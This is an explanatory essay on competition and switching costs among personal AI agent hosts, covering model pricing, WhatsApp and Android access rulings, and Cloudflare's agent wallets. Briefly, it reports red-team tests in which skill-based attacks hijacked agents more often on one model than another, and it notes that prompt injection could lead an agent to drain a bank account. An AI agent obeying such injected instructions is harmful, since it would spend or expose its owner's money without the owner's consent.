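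Renting an open-weight model still reduces dependence on its developer. Several companies can run the same model, so a user who dislikes one company's price can switch to another. The developer can't withdraw a version it has already published, though it can choose not to release the next one.

Switching to a cheaper model can weaken security. In the *AutoRedClaw* tests on OpenClaw, attacks through skills succeeded about three times as often against a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, as against Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is only one comparison, and it didn't include Kimi. But a household that changes models to save money could easily make its agent more vulnerable to hijacking by strangers.

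Closed models have become cheap too. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of a word. Suppose an agent reads two million tokens a day and writes 100,000. At the prices OpenClaw lists, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 would cost

2 × $4 + 0.1 × $20 = $10 a day.

Anthropic's much smaller Haiku 5.5 would cost 25 cents a day, or $7.50 a month, if each request stayed under 100,000 tokens. At that price, a household with simple errands would hardly notice losing the use of a subscription. Open-weight models may therefore matter most because they limit what Anthropic and OpenAI can charge, which helps even people who never use one. They don't reduce the power of companies further along the chain, since an airline that refuses agents will also refuse one that runs on an open-weight model such as Kimi.

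### What an owner can take to another host

The locksmith can change email host fairly easily by copying the mailbox and pointing the domain's MX record at the new host. The address stays the same, so customers notice nothing. Someone with a gmail.com address can copy the messages but can't move the address to another host.

An agent's owner has more to move when switching providers. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority warns that people may struggle to take their data, preferences or agent's "memory" to another provider. It calls portability "a structural condition for dynamic markets".

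| What has to move | Email on the owner's domain | Self-hosted agent | Hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Copy the mailbox | Copy the memory | Only what the host lets users export |
| Permissions | Few to renew | Mostly stay with the owner | Owner reconnects each service |
| Reputation | Domain's record stays | Stays if the agent signs with a key on the owner's domain | Stays with the host if the agent uses the host's key |

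Even memory, which looks like the easiest part to move, may not transfer completely. A list of preferred seats and dietary needs is just text, but text may not capture everything an agent has built up. According to OpenClaw's instructions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 can use reasoning saved by Sonnet 5 but not by Opus 5, and no other model can read the reasoning Sonnet 5.5 saves. A user who switches models in the middle of a long task keeps the conversation but can lose some of the reasoning behind it.

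Permissions are harder to move to a new host, and some of that difficulty protects the customer. If a host could transfer a customer's bank access to another company without asking the bank, a thief could imitate the procedure. The customer therefore has to approve the new host at each service, which could take an evening for someone with dozens of connected apps.

An agent's reputation is tied to the name it uses. An owner whose agent signs requests under the owner's domain can change hosts and keep the agent's record, much as the locksmith keeps an email address. But if websites know the agent only as Muse, a Muse user has no individual record to take to another host.

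Switching costs translate directly into room to raise prices. Suppose moving an agent takes five hours, its owner values each hour at $20, and the owner expects to stay with the new host for two years. Moving then costs $100, or about $4.20 for each month of use. The current host can charge up to that much more than an equally good rival before leaving becomes worthwhile. With a million customers, that comes to $50 million a year. A tool that cut the move to half an hour would reduce the figure to $5 million. (All of these numbers are invented.)

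### WhatsApp and rival assistants

Meta complained when Amazon refused Muse, but it had already shut rival assistants out of its own messaging service, WhatsApp. On October 15, 2025, it introduced a policy that banned general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's business interface, which companies use to exchange messages with customers. When the ban took effect in January, WhatsApp users still had Meta AI but lost ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller services such as Luzia and Poke, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored*.

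In March 2026 Meta let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) says the fee has the same effect in practice as the ban. On June 9 the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the old terms, under which access was free, and told it to keep them until the antitrust investigation ends. Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its yearly turnover if it disobeys. The Commission had issued only one other order of this kind under its current antitrust regulation, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. It acted early because it believed smaller assistants could lose the market before a final decision.

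Meta said it would appeal. Its main objection, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*, is that the order lets some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free. That is a fair point about OpenAI, which could afford to pay, but a weaker one about a small company like Luzia. A fee that no rival could afford would have the same effect as a ban. A modest fee that Meta's own assistant also had to pay might have met both concerns.

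The order protects companies that offer assistants through the business interface. A household that connected its own OpenClaw agent to WhatsApp might not benefit.

### Android and the power to certify

Google's case links market power to security more directly. Android gives Google's assistant, Gemini, access to functions that rival assistants can't fully use. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open them under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that puts extra duties on the largest digital platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), users will be able to call up a rival assistant by voice and have it act inside other apps, for example to book a taxi. About 60% of phone owners in the EU use Android, and the changes should start to reach them in July 2027.

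The order leaves Google a good deal of control. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, finds that five of the decision's twelve features require certification. These five include reading data from other apps and operating the screen, which are among the features a personal agent needs most. Google or a body it approves will decide whether a rival is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google can also suspend a certified rival on consistent evidence of serious harm to users, and it chooses who hears appeals.

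The analysis contrasts this with an earlier Apple decision, in which the Commission said a platform could not choose which companies benefit from the law. It also criticizes phrases like "adequately hardened" as hard for the Commission to test.

The free-market think tank EPICENTER criticized the policy in *The DMA Compliance Trap*, published in April 2026, before the final decision. It argued that opening Android's deepest functions would conflict with another EU law, which requires products to grant only the access they need. It also warned that the Commission had designed the rules for chatbots and had no way to revise them as assistants began to act on their own.

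An assistant that can operate every app can also empty a bank account after a successful prompt injection, so someone should check it first. But Google competes with the companies it will be checking. An independent body with published tests could give users similar protection without that conflict of interest. Small developers would still struggle if the tests were expensive, and OpenClaw would probably need its foundation to apply on behalf of everyone who uses it.

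### Cloudflare as a seller to both sides

Cloudflare already screens visitors for websites, rents out browsers and keeps a list of signed agents. On August 4, 2026, it announced that it would also give agents an identity and a wallet (Cloudflare, 2026). The identity, called cloudflare.pay, will let a merchant confirm that an agent acts for a particular customer (Roberts, 2026). The merchant does not need to learn the customer's real name, according to CFOtech US.

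The owner will fund a main wallet with stablecoins, digital tokens that aim to keep a steady value. Each agent will get a smaller wallet with a spending cap, a list of approved merchants and a limit on each purchase. This would protect the owner well, since a hijacked agent could lose only what it could spend within those limits.

A month earlier, Cloudflare had announced its Monetization Gateway. According to The Defiant, the gateway will let websites charge agents for each request, so Cloudflare can serve both the buyer and the seller on a network that by its own count covers one in five websites. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Issues AI Agents a Wallet and Identity* (2026) quotes Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, as arguing that when an agent arrives, "you need to know who sent it".

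A company in this position could favor agents that use the identity and wallet it provides, perhaps just by setting a default that most websites never change. There is no evidence that Cloudflare has done so. Cloudflare said in its August documentation that customers could so far only reserve a name.

The payments use x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that also works with other companies' wallets. The sums are also small. The Defiant cites a count of $41.2 million in x402 payments across all providers, including tests. A hypothetical 2% fee on that total would bring in about $824,000. For now, the power to decide which agents websites trust looks more valuable than the fees.

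An agent's cloudflare.pay identity, like a gmail.com address, sits under a company's domain, so a customer who leaves Cloudflare will probably lose it. Owners could avoid this by using their own domains for their agents' identities.

Card companies could gain similar influence. The Block's *Cloudflare kicks off stablecoin wallet rollout for AI agents* reports that Visa, Mastercard and American Express are working with Cloudflare on standards that help merchants identify trusted agents. If shops required a card network's approval, a self-hosted agent without it could still browse their sites but could not buy from them.

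### British and American authorities

The CMA has so far relied on guidance. In a March 2026 paper, it recommended open standards and shared protocols so that people can switch agents, but rejected "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" as a threat to growth. On October 30, the CMA and Britain's other digital regulators published a joint statement on protecting people and businesses as agents spread.

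Existing British law could still apply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI and Consumer Markets* lists several ways a dominant company could break it, including favouring its own services, refusing supply and margin squeeze. In a margin squeeze, a company sells rivals an essential input at a price that leaves them no room to compete with its own product.

Anthropic's April change looks a little like one, because the same model cost far more in OpenClaw than in Claude Code. But the law requires dominance, and OpenAI offered OpenClaw users a subscription within a month. A company whose customers can leave that quickly is probably not dominant. The argument would be stronger if all the leading providers adopted the same policy.

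American competition agencies appear to have taken no comparable action over agents' access to platforms. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff warned that the big cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic could make it harder for AI developers to change cloud provider, but the warning concerned models rather than personal agents. The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity is a private lawsuit. The merger guidelines would help only if hosts bought one another, and Meta or OpenAI could reach a very large market share without buying anyone.

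### What users gain from scale

Large companies can offer users a good deal. Claude plans give people far more model use than the same money would buy at metered prices, and Muse is free for most users. The CMA expects agents to save people time and perhaps find them lower prices, and it expects those who now have the least time to compare offers to benefit most. A big host can also afford security staff and spot attacks across many customers.

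Prices have fallen while several providers compete. The Next Web gave the April price of Claude Sonnet 4.6 as $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. OpenClaw now lists the newer Sonnet 5.5 at $2 and $10, a third less. The saving may be smaller if the newer model uses more tokens for the same job.

Hosts may get most of the savings from scale well before one of them dominates. Suppose good security costs a host $50 million a year, whatever its size. That comes to $50 a year per user with a million users, $5 with ten million and 50 cents with a hundred million. Replacing ten hosts of ten million users each with a single host would save each user $4.50 a year. If moving an agent were as costly as in the earlier example, the single host could cancel that saving with about five weeks of higher prices. Users would be better off with a single host only if its security kept improving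 with size by enough to outweigh the higher price, or if they could leave easily enough to keep the price down.
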